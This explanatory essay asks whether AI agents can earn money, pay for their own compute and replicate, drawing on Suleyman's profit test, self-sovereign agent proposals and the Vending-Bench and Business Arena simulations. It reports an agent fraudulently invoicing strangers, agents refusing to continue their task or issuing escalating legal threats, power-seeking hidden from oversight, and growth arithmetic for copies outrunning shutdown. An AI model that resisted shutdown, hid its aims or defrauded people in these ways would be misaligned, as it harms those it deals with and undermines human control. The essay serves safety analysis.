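Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, similarly finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but thinks it may predict little. One cannot always tell which of an agent's options would give it more power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, and an agent trying to cover its server bill is far from that position.

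Some defenders rely on how developers train models, as well as on what most possible goals would favor. Training may reward seeking power because it often leads to useful results. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, penalizing a model whenever it visibly seeks power could teach it to do so discreetly, or where nobody is watching closely. This argument seems especially relevant to an agent trained to make a profit, since its developer would be directly rewarding it for acquiring resources.

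The critics have a strong case against predicting catastrophe from instrumental convergence alone, but a weaker one against testing whether an AI can support itself. An agent that opened accounts and rented servers without permission would be far from disempowering humanity, but its developer would still have lost control of it in an important way. To do this, the agent would need only a modest incentive and the ability to act on it. Recorded cases of agents acquiring resources without being asked to are better evidence about such behavior than a theorem about random goals.

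### Why attention has moved to AI research

Google's published tests had changed by 2025. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) assesses the model in four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. Self-proliferation, which had its own entry in the 2023 report, is not among them. In the machine-learning research tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the human baseline on average, but in two cases its best attempts beat the best solutions by human experts. METR has moved in the same direction; its November 2026 update concerns abilities relevant to AI research.

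One likely reason is that an AI doing research inside a company does not have to support itself, because the company provides the money and hardware and holds the weights. The AI could therefore have large effects long before any AI could run a profitable business on its own. Better AI research would also speed up progress on other abilities, including those that make up ARA. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that automating AI research could accelerate loss-of-control scenarios.

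Research ability is also quicker to measure than profit, because a computer can often score a model's solution against an expert's within hours. In a test of whether an agent can support itself, a bank's identity check might stop an otherwise capable agent on the first day, and the evaluator would learn little about its other abilities.

Some evaluators still test self-replication separately. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent must keep a service running while an automated process periodically shuts parts of it down to reclaim resources. The researchers watch whether the agent copies itself in response. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on self-replication and AI research.

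Evaluators also learn little from tests of research ability about what happens when someone steals a model or downloads an open one, the situation METR had in mind when it left escape out of its definition. The developer no longer pays for that copy's hardware and cannot switch it off. If the new owner stopped paying, how long the model kept running would depend on whether it could earn money or get computing power by other means.

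## Where the two abilities overlap and where they differ

An agent that can run a shop at a profit already has much of what it would need to pay its own bills. Backlund and Petersson (2025) made this point in *Vending-Bench*, which tests language models on running a simulated vending-machine business. The task requires acquiring capital and managing resources, which they describe as having "dual-use potential". Many valuable applications of AI depend on these abilities, and so do many of the hypothetical scenarios in which AI is dangerous. They were uneasy about their own benchmark because developers who train models to score well on it may strengthen the ability it is meant to warn about.

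The term "dual-use" could mean only that progress on one ability tends to help with the other, or it could mean that any agent with one ability has the other, so that a single test would settle both debates. Backlund and Petersson don't make the stronger claim. They say that acquiring capital is necessary in many dangerous scenarios, but not that it is sufficient in any of them.

### The argument for a complete overlap

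The case for treating the two abilities as one rests on three premises:

1. To make money in an open market for months, an agent has to find something that people will pay for, plan ahead, persuade strangers and recover from its mistakes.
2. An agent that paid its own way would face the same customers, suppliers and competitors, so it would need the same skills.
3. Computing power is for sale, so an agent that makes a profit can buy what it needs to keep running.

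If all of these were true, an agent with either ability would have the other as well.

The premise about what trade demands holds up fairly well, except for lucky or very simple businesses. Vending-Bench supports the part about recovering from mistakes. Stocking a machine and setting prices are easy, but every model that Backlund and Petersson tested in early 2025 had runs that went wrong. A model would misread a delivery schedule, forget an order or get stuck on something irrelevant, and it rarely recovered.

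It is much less clear that self-support takes the same skills. An agent can pay for cloud computing with money from a shop, a fraud or a sympathetic stranger. Suleyman's test also requires a gain of $900,000 in a few months, while a self-supporting agent only has to cover its costs. But it has to keep covering them indefinitely, whereas an agent could pass the test with one hit product and have nothing to sell the following year.

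The third premise, that profit buys computing power, requires the most assumptions. The agent must control the money, some profit must remain after paying for the model, and somebody must be willing to sell computing power to an AI. Being good at business guarantees none of these. A fund manager who makes millions for clients can still struggle to pay the rent after losing the job, because the money belongs to the clients. Suleyman said in Marketplace's *It's imperative* (2023) that the goal of his test was not necessarily to make money and that he was using the dollar as a unit of measurement, whereas a self-supporting agent needs money it can spend.

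So the overlap is real but partial. Better business skills make self-support easier, yet an agent could have either ability without the other.

### Eight component skills

The table compares what each ability requires. The middle column covers the strong form of the economic test, in which an agent starts a business and profits from it.

| Skill | To pass a test of generality | To support itself |
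|---|---|---|
| Finding an opportunity | Yes | Yes, but one lasting source of income is enough |
| Planning for months | Yes | Usually; less so if income is steady |
| Persuading and negotiating | Yes | Usually; some income, such as trading profits, requires little of either |
| Recovering from failure | Yes | Yes, for as long as it runs |
| Holding accounts | No; a person can open them | Yes; it needs money that it can spend itself |
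| Buying computing power | No; the tester can pay | Yes |
| Running its own model | No; the developer can run it | Not while a company will sell it access |
| Continuing against opposition | Only against ordinary competitors | Only if someone tries to stop it |

The columns mostly agree about business skills. They differ over access to banks, hardware and the model itself, which people usually provide.

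Bank accounts are the clearest case. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) left a human to give approval at various points, open the account and sign the contracts. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes a real company whose AI operator, Tally, has $100 and 60 days to bring in $10,000. A human set up the accounts beforehand, since these were "bank-side things an AI legally can't do". In a 24-hour trial in July 2026, described in Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, people gave an agent even more: a computer, an iPhone app already in the App Store, a checking account and a virtual Visa card.

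This kind of help only slightly weakens profit as evidence of skill, because human founders also rely on banks to open their accounts. It matters much more for whether an agent can support itself, since whoever opened the account can usually close it. Bottleneck Labs also gave its agent unlimited tokens, so it could ignore the cost of running its own model.

An AI agent with a cryptocurrency wallet doesn't need a bank, but it may still depend on the company that runs its model. In February 2026 a programmer named Sigil Wen announced that he had created the first AI to fund its own existence. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, thought this was bad for the world. He also pointed out that highly centralized companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run the models, according to Cryptoast's French report *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?*. An agent can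 support itself in the sense that it pays such a company from its own wallet, but the company can stop serving it at any time. An agent with an open model's weights doesn't have this problem, though it has to rent or buy the hardware to run them.

The two abilities also differ in how much opposition the agent must overcome. An agent running an ordinary business would face competitors, but it could pay its bills for years if nobody tried to shut it down. Safety evaluators worry about an agent that keeps operating after its developer, its bank or the police have tried to stop it. Such an agent would have to replace accounts and servers faster than people could freeze or block them, a skill that running an ordinary business does not teach.

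### Agents with both abilities, one of them, or neither

Wen's project, Automaton, is a design for an agent with both abilities. Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*, a Portuguese report from August 2026, explains how it is supposed to work. The agent pays for its servers and processing from a cryptocurrency wallet and stops if the balance reaches zero. To keep running, it can create products, launch websites and sell services to real customers. If it makes enough profit, it can start a copy of itself and fund the copy's wallet. An Automaton that did all this in several unrelated trades would be both general and self-supporting. But Pplware gives no figures for what the agent has earned, so its report doesn't show whether the design works.

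An agent that passed Suleyman's test on his own terms would be general but dependent. Running Unattended describes a suitable setup for such an agent, though it had no revenue on its second day. If Tally reached $10,000 and then did the same in three other trades, that would be good evidence of generality. But the person who supplied the prepaid card could still end the business by canceling the card, and the model's developer could do so by refusing to run the model. Most human employees are in a similar position, as they are good at their jobs but depend on an employer's equipment and customers.

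An AI can support itself without being general if its income comes from a single trick or from people's generosity. An agent called Pip came close to this in September 2026, according to newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία*, a Greek report that draws partly on the journal *Nature*. Pip runs on iLands, a platform where each agent has a limited supply of tokens and becomes inactive when they run out, until someone adds money to its account. Pip emailed Henry Shevlin, a philosopher who studies whether machines could be conscious, to ask for small paid jobs, and told him it had enough left for about two and a half months.

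Shevlin posted the email on X. According to the platform, one reader then gave Pip a $20 job, and another paid it $50 to describe what existing as an AI agent is like. Both customers came from the publicity, and the second was paying for the novelty of an AI seller. Demand for that novelty will probably fade, because iLands has about 80,000 active agents and researchers already receive many similar requests. Until then, an agent might keep itself running with very little business skill, though two payments don't show that Pip could do so month after month.

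Tally's business has a milder form of the same problem. Tally sells a $39 guide to running an agent like itself, and the sales page says that buyers are also backing the experiment. If the guide sold well, it would be hard to tell how many buyers wanted the guide and how many wanted to see an AI succeed.

*7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) describes agents that showed neither ability. Each of seven agents had $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. None had any revenue after 72 hours, though three days is too short to prove that they never would have earned any. One agent, running on the model Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs had to void the invoices. If a few recipients had paid, the agent would have had money for servers and been closer to supporting itself, but nobody would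 have learned whether it could sell something that people wanted.

### Wiblin's question to Suleyman

Suleyman both proposed his test and warned about uncontrolled AI, so he has had to explain how the two abilities fit together. Rob Wiblin of the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours interviewed him in September 2023. Wiblin had noticed that Suleyman thought an AI might pass the test within two years but did not expect a need to slow AI progress for perhaps another ten. Turning $100,000 into $1 million sounded to Wiblin like a very general task that would take superhuman performance, at least as measured by profit. He asked how a model that could do this might still be a decade away from being dangerous.

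Suleyman replied that his test allowed for "minor human oversight". A person would have to register the company and manage the bank account, although the AI could do the individual parts of the work by itself. He then distinguished a model that is dangerous in itself from a technology that lets people with bad intentions do serious harm at scale. Wiblin suggested that misuse was the near-term worry, and that a model acting "against human efforts to control it" was at least ten years away. Suleyman agreed and called this the key distinction between misuse and autonomy. He added that by "ten years" he meant only the medium term, and that he saw a nontrivial chance of some kind of existential threat within the decade.

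He also named two capabilities to track because they could bring the danger closer. One was autonomy by default, where developers build a model to set its own goals and make decisions without human oversight. The other was recursive self-improvement, where a model changes its own code and retrains itself. He did not mention earning money. When Wiblin objected that many people were already trying to build autonomous agents, Suleyman said that such agents were not necessarily an existential threat, but were the start of a path toward a greater threat.

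His answer shows that an agent could pass the test while still depending on people. The person who manages the bank account can refuse a payment, and the developer can withdraw the model, so the agent may be easy to stop even if it is very capable.

The person in Suleyman's test contributes very little skill, though how much they do varies between his statements. In his July column, a human gives approval at various points. In the Marketplace interview, the AI might do everything with perhaps "a little bit of intervention where there are legal requirements". If the human adds only a signature, the AI already has the business skills it would need to support itself, and it could have an accomplice sign or pay someone to do it.

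The distinction between misuse and autonomy is also less sharp than his answer requires. Someone could download an open model, tell it to keep itself running by any means, and lose interest a month later. This would begin as misuse and, if the agent found an income, continue as autonomy. The agent would not need to design its own goals or rewrite its code. Wen, apparently with no wish to do harm, has already built an agent whose purpose is to earn enough money to keep itself running.

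Suleyman sounds more worried in his column than in his interview. He writes that there should be a conversation, and likely a pause, before anyone releases such a system, and he presents the test as a warning. He also predicts that AIs that pass could hack rivals and take enemy territory on behalf of any person or organization. A pause before release would still allow research to continue, so the column does not contradict what he told Wiblin. But it does mean he expected a pass to raise serious safety problems in about two years rather than ten.

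Suleyman added resources to his list of dangerous capabilities after he had moved to Microsoft. In a clip quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI chief warns future systems may need "military-grade intervention"*, he says that in five to ten years' time, it would take "military-grade intervention" to stop an AI that could modify its own code, set its own goals, act autonomously and accrue its own resources. The clip came from an Instagram account, so its date and occasion are unclear. He said something similar to the BBC in September 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *'Everybody Must Be Aligned'*, he cautioned companies against building systems that can set their own objectives, earn money and own assets. Eastern Eye's *AI Could Become a 'New Silicon Species', Says Mustafa Suleyman* quotes him as saying that companies that continued in this direction would be creating a "new silicon species"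 that would "no doubt compete with us for resources".

Suleyman proposed a test of whether AI can make $1 million, and he has also warned companies against building AI that earns money. The two positions are consistent if the danger is an AI that keeps its earnings and chooses what to do with them, because in his test a person sets the goal and holds the account. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025) similarly describes AI that serves people and stays within limits.

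But people decide who owns the money when they set up the system, and that choice does not affect what the model can do. A model that could earn $1 million for a company could probably earn it for itself if someone gave it the account. Suleyman's answer therefore removes the tension only for an agent whose owner is careful and keeps control of it, because a thief or a careless user could set up the same underlying model differently.

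### What a money-making agent would still need

To support itself, an agent that can already make money must also control its earnings so that nobody can withhold them. It needs a company that will sell it computing power, or a way around such companies' checks. It also needs lasting access to a model, through either a copy of the weights or a developer that keeps selling it access. If people want to stop it, it must be able to replace any of these it loses. An agent could get most of this from one cooperative person without becoming any better at business.

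Banning fraud from a money-making test makes a profit better evidence of generality. But an agent that fails such a test might still be able to pay for its servers through crime, such as sending false invoices, so the failure gives safety evaluators little reassurance.

The law also makes it harder to run a test without human help. If Running Unattended is right about what an AI may legally do at a bank, an agent that uses one must either break the law or rely on a person, so testers who want a lawful result have to accept some help. Help with decisions, such as choosing the product or rescuing a failing plan, weakens the evidence for generality. Help with access, such as opening an account, leaves that evidence mostly intact but does not show that the agent can operate without a sponsor. Help that the agent finds and pays for out of its earnings doesn't weaken the evidence for either ability,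 since every business buys services from people.

Finally, the agent's income has to cover the full cost of running its model, which testers often pay and leave out of the agent's budget. In the trial with seven agents, Bottleneck Labs spent around $2,800 running the models, or about $400 per agent. Each agent had $300 to invest, so an agent that doubled its money in those three days would still have earned about $100 less than it cost to run.

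## What an AI must earn to keep itself running

Five quantities determine whether an agent can pay for its own model, and how fast it could multiply if it can:

- r, the net revenue that one copy of the agent earns per day, after paying for goods, advertising, fees and refunds;
- c, its running cost per day, which covers the model, servers, accounts and any human help it pays for;
- s = r − c, its daily surplus;
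- B, its cash reserve;
- K, the cost of setting up one more copy.

### Breaking even

An agent supports itself if s ≥ 0. One with no revenue lasts B/c days, so $300 would keep it running for 30 days at $10 a day. An agent that earns some revenue but less than it spends lasts B/(c − r) days. If it earned $8 a day, the same $300 would last 150 days.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, state the same condition as E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is the agent's expected revenue and C is its total cost over the same period. They divide the cost into inference, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and retries. Retries add to the cost because the agent pays for the tokens in failed attempts too.

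An agent whose expected revenue exceeds its costs can still go broke if it starts with too little money. Suppose an agent costs $10 a day to run and has a 1 in 30 chance each day of making a $400 sale. It earns about $13 a day on average, but if it starts with $100, it has a 71% chance of running out of money before its first sale.

### Paying for copies

If an agent spends its whole daily surplus, s, on copies that cost K each to set up, and each copy does as well as the original, then N copies earn Ns per day, which buys Ns/K new copies. The number of copies therefore grows by a fraction g = s/K per day and doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) days. With a surplus of $10 per day and a set-up cost of $200, g is 5% and the number doubles every 14 days. If a copy costs $2,000 to set up, doubling takes 139 days.

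K is usually more than the price of a server, because a new copy needs money to keep running until it makes a sale. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, simulated a program that has to make this choice. It shares freely licensed videos from rented servers, pays in Bitcoin, and follows fixed rules instead of using a language model. When a copy has enough money, it rents a 30-day server for a new copy and gives that copy 40% of its remaining Bitcoin.

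Each server cost €3.27 a day. In one simulation, the program started with €10,000 and no income, enough to pay for 3,061 days of server time shared among all its copies. A single copy could have run for more than eight years, but the program grew to 33 copies within 25 days, and the last one stopped on day 153. Copying protects the group against the loss of any one server, but running more copies uses up the money faster.

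In a second simulation, the program had an income and kept 40 to 80 copies running for most of 510 simulated days. Dogariu and Pouwelse had set that income at ten times the rent, partly because their simulated payment network lost about half the payments. The result shows that the copying software works with a large surplus, but not that customers would provide one. Storage on these servers cost about ten times the commercial rate. Copies that kept smaller reserves multiplied about 50% faster while income was coming in, and they did not die more often when it paused. The pauses were short, though, and a long one might have favored copies with larger reserves.

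### Where growth stops

The growth formula assumes that r stays the same however many copies there are. In practice, customers will spend only so much on any one service. If they spend D dollars a day and N copies share it equally, each copy receives D/N. Growth stops when D/N falls to c, so the market can support at most D/c copies. A market worth $10,000 a day could support about 333 copies that cost $30 a day each.

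Growth would probably stop sooner because copies would compete on price with each other and with rivals who rent the same model and offer the same service. Dogariu and Pouwelse's simulation doesn't test this, because its total income rose with the number of copies. An agent that could move into unrelated trades would have more room to grow, so generality would help it multiply as well as survive.

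Qu and colleagues add that an agent can persist only if its copies appear faster than people shut them down. If g is 5% a day and cloud companies close 6% of the copies each day, the group shrinks even though every copy makes a profit.

### Two businesses and their token bills

In the first Vending-Bench study, by Backlund and Petersson, the best model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It started each simulated business with $500 and finished with an average net worth of $2,217.93, a gain of about $1,718. Most runs in the study used around 25 million tokens. At that usage, the business would have covered the cost of its model at any price below roughly $69 per million tokens.

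That is a generous margin on paper, since the seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' trial paid an average of about $10 per million tokens, and at that price a vending-machine run would have cost $250. But net worth includes unsold stock at its wholesale price, and a cloud company won't accept stock as payment. Of the ten runs by the two best models, only one ended with more than $500 in cash.

The trial's inference bill was $2,800 for 72 hours, or $133 per agent per day. The agents spent another $360 on advertising, subscriptions and other purchases, which brings c to about $150. With no revenue, an agent that had to pay for its model out of its $300 would have run out of money after two days. Continuous work would probably have cost more than $133 a day, since Bottleneck Labs halted two of the runs early and most agents were inactive for much of the time.

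The agents in the trial each used about 13.4 million tokens a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used about 0.2 million per simulated day in Vending-Bench, based on an average run of roughly 120 days. Part of the reason for the difference is that Vending-Bench lets an agent skip to the next morning with a single command, whereas the agents in the trial had to build their own websites and operate real computers.

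The other difference is where customers come from. Vending-Bench calculates each day's sales with a formula, so a stocked machine with sensible prices will sell something. Bottleneck Labs' agents had to find people who wanted what they offered, but found no buyers. Cheaper tokens would have reduced their losses without giving them any revenue.

### Running an open model on rented hardware

DeepSeek V4 Flash is one of the smaller capable models whose weights an agent could download and run itself. Running it realistically takes at least two Nvidia H200 chips, according to the cloud company Yotta Labs (2026). Another cloud company, Nebius, has charged $5.40 an hour for each H200 since 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At that price, renting two costs $259 a day, or about $95,000 a year.

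DeepSeek also sells access to the model. Thunder Compute, which rents out hardware, lists starting prices of $0.14 per million input tokens (the text a model reads) and $0.28 per million output tokens (the text it writes). At those prices, the average workload of an agent in Bottleneck Labs' trial would cost about $2 a day. Yotta Labs quotes $0.44 per million tokens, which would raise the cost to about $6 a day.

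The essay *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* describes a hypothetical freelancing agent that earns $40 for building a simple web page. The table shows how many such jobs an agent would need each day to cover these costs if it used 13.4 million tokens a day, like the agents in the trial.

| How the agent gets its model | Cost per day | $40 jobs needed per day |
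|---|---|---|
| Mix of models in Bottleneck Labs' trial | $133 | 3.3 |
| V4 Flash, bought from DeepSeek | about $2 | 0.05 (one every 20 days) |
| V4 Flash on two rented H200s | $259 | 6.5 |
| The larger V4 Pro on eight rented H200s | $1,037 | 26 |
| V4 Flash on eight rented B200s, shared by about 70 copies | $23 | 0.6 |

A private server is expensive for a single agent because the agent leaves it idle most of the time. Lambda, another company that rents out hardware, measured V4 Flash processing 11,000 tokens a second on a server with Nvidia's newer B200 chips, enough for about 70 copies working at the trial's pace. If the test used all eight of the chips such a server normally holds, renting them from Nebius would cost $1,632 a day, or $23 per copy. A group of copies might therefore be able to afford a private server even if a single copy could not.

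Buying access would still be cheaper, partly because large companies pay much less for hardware. *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, by the chip and data center research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that a B200 costs a large cloud company $1.73 an hour to own, while Nebius rents one out for $8.50. The firm puts the cost of running V4 Pro for agents at $0.08 per million tokens on hardware a company owns. The same calculation gives $0.39 at Nebius's rental price.

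An agent can therefore use a very cheap model that somebody else can withdraw, or an expensive one that it controls itself. These costs are no evidence that V4 Flash could win even one $40 job, and a weaker model might use more tokens in trying.

### Cheaper tokens, dearer hardware

Developers have made models cheaper to run partly by changing their design. According to NVIDIA, the DeepSeek V4 models need 73% less computation per token than the previous version, V3.2, and 90% less memory to hold the text they are working on. Better software also lowers the cost on existing chips. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* shows that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash became cheaper to run on two kinds of chip within weeks in October 2026.

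The chips have become more expensive to rent. Between January and the autumn of 2026, rental prices rose 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the older H100, according to figures from the investment firm a16z cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. It also reported that capacity without a long contract was sold out for every type of chip, so an agent with money might have found nothing to rent.

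A falling token price does not guarantee cheaper work. The cost of a finished task is the price per token, multiplied by the tokens used per attempt, divided by the chance of success. If the price halves while an agent uses three times as many tokens, the task costs 50% more. Qu and colleagues cite the developer of the model MiniMax M2.5 as reporting a running cost of about $1 an hour, but they describe advanced agent software such as OpenClaw as extremely token-intensive.

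Low success rates can matter even more. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark based on freelance projects, in which a leading agent completed 2.5% of projects to an acceptable standard. At that rate, an agent would pay for an average of 40 attempts per success. If each attempt cost $5, each success would cost $200, which is more than many freelance jobs pay. Newer models probably succeed more often, which would lower the cost per project even if token prices stayed the same.

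Cheaper tokens also help an agent's competitors. If every seller's costs fall by half, customers can expect lower prices, and r may fall along with c. An agent gains a lasting advantage only if its costs fall faster than its rivals' or it can do something they can't.

### What a self-sovereign agent would need

Qu and colleagues use "self-sovereign agent" for a persistent AI system that gets and spends the resources it needs to keep running, without ongoing human involvement. They describe four levels of independence:

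1. The agent uses tools, but a human sponsor pays for everything.
2. It earns enough to cover its costs, but closing its server or account still stops it.
3. It copies itself to other servers, so that no single closure is enough.
4. It also revises its own strategies and code when conditions change.

The second level depends on the "economic loop," in which the agent earns money, receives it in a cryptocurrency wallet, and uses it to pay for its model and servers while keeping some in reserve. Whoever has the wallet's cryptographic key can spend the money, and some companies already sell access to models and servers for cryptocurrency. The third level adds the "replication loop," in which the agent uses its savings to set up copies of itself on other servers.

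Qu and colleagues think that early versions are more likely to share a wallet with their developer, or to pay the developer a kind of tax, than to keep everything they earn. A tax of half the surplus in the example above would cut g from 5% to 2.5% a day, and the number of copies would take 28 days to double instead of 14.

The paper argues that the parts of such a system already exist, but it offers little evidence for the economic loop. In one example, a LinkedIn user said that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, enough to cover some of the costs in the table but not others, and Qu and colleagues don't report what the agent cost to run. They also mention Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun, where agents reproduce and compete. They say most such systems rely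 on issuing meme coins, cryptocurrencies whose value depends mainly on jokes and attention. A platform could cut off that income by changing its rules.

Qu and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions. Agents still make small errors that build up over long jobs, and changing their own instructions or strategies can damage their existing abilities. Researchers also lack good benchmarks that measure revenue and running costs together. Qu and colleagues say scaling alone will not remove these barriers, so they partly agree with the skeptics in the debate about generality.

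They nevertheless call self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility. They answer doubts about money by arguing that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow trade, or only some of the time. The low cost of access to an open model supports this, because at $2 a day an agent could keep running on very little work. But copies would run out of customers soonest in a narrow trade, so the argument is stronger for one surviving agent than for a growing population.

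### Projects that build self-funding agents

Wen's Automaton is the best-known attempt to build such an agent. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), which summarizes an interview with Wen, reports a claim that thousands of agents were running autonomously in February 2026. They were supposedly using up $1,000 of server credit within minutes as they competed to make money from prediction markets and software subscriptions. Even if accurate, the claim covers the agents' spending but not their earnings. Wen also expects agents to outnumber people as inference gets cheaper, but that would also require enough paying customers.

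No independent audit of Automaton's earnings seems to have been published. Tiphis's *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a first-person account by an agent on Conway Cloud, the service built for these agents, gives a less flattering picture than Wen does. The post reports that after more than 230 hours the agent had $7.61 of credit left and all 371 worker agents it had created were dead. It names tips for its articles as the main source of income and ends by asking for one. It doesn't say how much anyone has paid, and readers can't tell how much of the post a person wrote.

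A separate project, dutchaiagency, is more open about its results. Its agents look for small programming jobs and enter contests that pay for the best submission. Its website shows how long the money will last and takes the balance from a public blockchain, so anyone can check it. The agents reported no confirmed revenue and had spent 1 USDC, about one dollar in cryptocurrency.

A public wallet is better evidence than a promoter's word, but it can still mislead. A payment from the developer looks much like one from a customer, and if someone pays for the model through a separate subscription, that cost never appears in the wallet. To show that an agent supports itself, a project would have to publish who paid the agent and for what, along with the full cost of its model, over a period long enough for the starting money to run out.

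## Results from simulated businesses

Most systematic evidence about AI and money-making comes from simulated businesses. An agent that mismanages one loses no real money, and researchers can rerun the same business with a different model.

### How Vending-Bench works

Backlund and Petersson published Vending-Bench in February 2025 through Andon Labs, a company they founded that tests AI systems. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine with twelve slots. It runs the business as follows:

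1. It uses a search engine to look up popular products and nearby wholesalers.
2. It emails the wholesalers to ask what they sell. If a wholesaler exists in the real world, GPT-4o writes the reply, using facts about the company from the web.
3. It orders by email, and the goods reach its storage a few days later.
4. It tells a second agent, which stands in for a human helper, to fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash.
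5. It moves on to the next day and receives a list of what sold.

The simulator calculates sales with a formula. GPT-4o gives each product a reference price, a normal level of daily sales and a sensitivity to price, so charging too much reduces sales. Sales also depend on the weekday, season, weather and variety of products, with some random variation.

Each model gets five runs of up to 2,000 messages. A run ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent's context includes only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, though it can keep notes. Its score is its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

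Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average, about $2,218, but its worst run ended with $476. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907, while GPT-4o finished with $335, less than it started with. One person with no prior knowledge of the task, using the same text interface, finished with $844 after five hours.

Andon Labs later described Claude Opus 4 as the first model to beat the human baseline. That conflicts with the 2025 averages, in which both Sonnet and o3-mini beat the person. Andon Labs might have meant consistency, since the person scored higher than the worst run of every model. But a single human run is weak evidence of how people would usually do.

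### How the early agents failed

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent tried to stock the machine before its order had arrived, a mistake many of the models made. They received an expected delivery date by email and tried to stock the goods on the morning of that date. The goods could arrive later in the day, so a person would have checked again in the afternoon.

The agent instead searched for a support team that did not exist and announced that the business was closed. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it emailed the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center to report an "ongoing cyber financial crime". It then refused to continue, saying that the business was dead and the matter was now for law enforcement.

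Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, too early, and concluded that a supplier had taken its money without sending the goods. It emailed the supplier legal threats every day. By the time it had shortened its deadline from 30 days to one second, it was demanding $30,926.50 over a $272.50 order.

Running out of memory does not explain these failures. On average, Sonnet stopped making sales 51 days after its 30,000-token memory had filled up, and in a separate experiment GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory. Each step of the job was easy, but the agents lacked the ability to notice that they had misunderstood their situation. That ability matters in almost any kind of work, so its absence counts against generality.

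The study also gives a little evidence about whether agents seek money without pressure. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini did not sell more and often just waited for the next day. It showed little tendency to accumulate resources for their own sake, although it was a small model even by the standards of the time.

### A harder year at the machine

Andon Labs made the second version, Vending-Bench 2, more like a real business. According to Epoch AI, suppliers try to exploit the agent, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. Each run covers a simulated year, and the score is the final bank balance, so unsold stock no longer counts.

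The agent also pays for its output tokens. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an unsigned summary, they cost $100 per million, and a run uses 60 million to 100 million of them. If both figures are right, the tokens cost $6,000 to $10,000 a year, about as much as the leading models had left at the end. The final balance would then be a better measure of self-support than profit before inference costs.

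In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 set a record with an average of $8,017.59, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro's $5,478.16, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a newer figure of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, but the article describes a competition between three models, so that figure may not be comparable with scores from agents running a machine alone.

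Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year. Opus 4.6 made about 13% of that, which shows that agents are missing many opportunities. The estimate is for a hypothetical strategy, not a person's actual earnings. The only human participant in the original study, which was easier but shorter, made a profit of $344.

The higher scores are good evidence that agents have become more reliable over long periods, but weaker evidence of generality, because they still run one kind of business with a fixed set of tools.

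### Broader businesses and human competition

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on a more varied job. The agent starts with $80,000 and runs a cross-border wholesale shop. It chooses what to sell and where, obtains the approvals each market requires, and deals with tariffs, advertising and buyers' questions. Its competitors change their prices as it works. The products, supplier prices and delivery times come from real listings on Alibaba.com.

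Each model ran the shop ten times. Average final net worth ranged from $20,856 for MiniMax M2.5 to $188,488 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But 51% of runs lost money, and only four models never lost money. Such frequent losses are a serious problem for an agent that has to support itself, because if it goes broke it cannot make up the loss in another run.

Some of the losses came from basic neglect. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 charged the same price in every country even though shipping and tariffs differed, and 98 of its 142 orders sold for less than they cost. It also averaged $51,750 in fines for trading without approval. Qwen 3.7 Max was too cautious and used only 22% of its starting money.

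Other agents recovered from serious mistakes. One GPT-5.5 run reached day 19 with no cash and about $90,000 tied up in inventory. The agent stopped its script, sold off slow-moving goods, paused its advertising and wrote a new program to restore its profit margins. Agents from early 2025 rarely recovered this way. Such a recovery is better evidence of generality than a high balance alone.

Human experts designed a strategy that made $436,195 in the same simulated market, more than twice the best model's average. The strategy used only information that the agents could see, and it updated its demand estimates as sales came in. Its designers presumably understood the simulator well, so the result is better evidence of how much money was available than of how much an ordinary shopkeeper would make.

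Pan and colleagues also checked whether an agent could score well without good business decisions. Choosing products by studying demand earned $63,600 more than the better of two simpler strategies, which were buying in bulk without research and buying only the cheapest goods. Sensible pricing, routing and customer service also beat neglect and shortcuts. These results make it less likely that the best models scored well through a trick, although there may be tricks the researchers didn't think to test.

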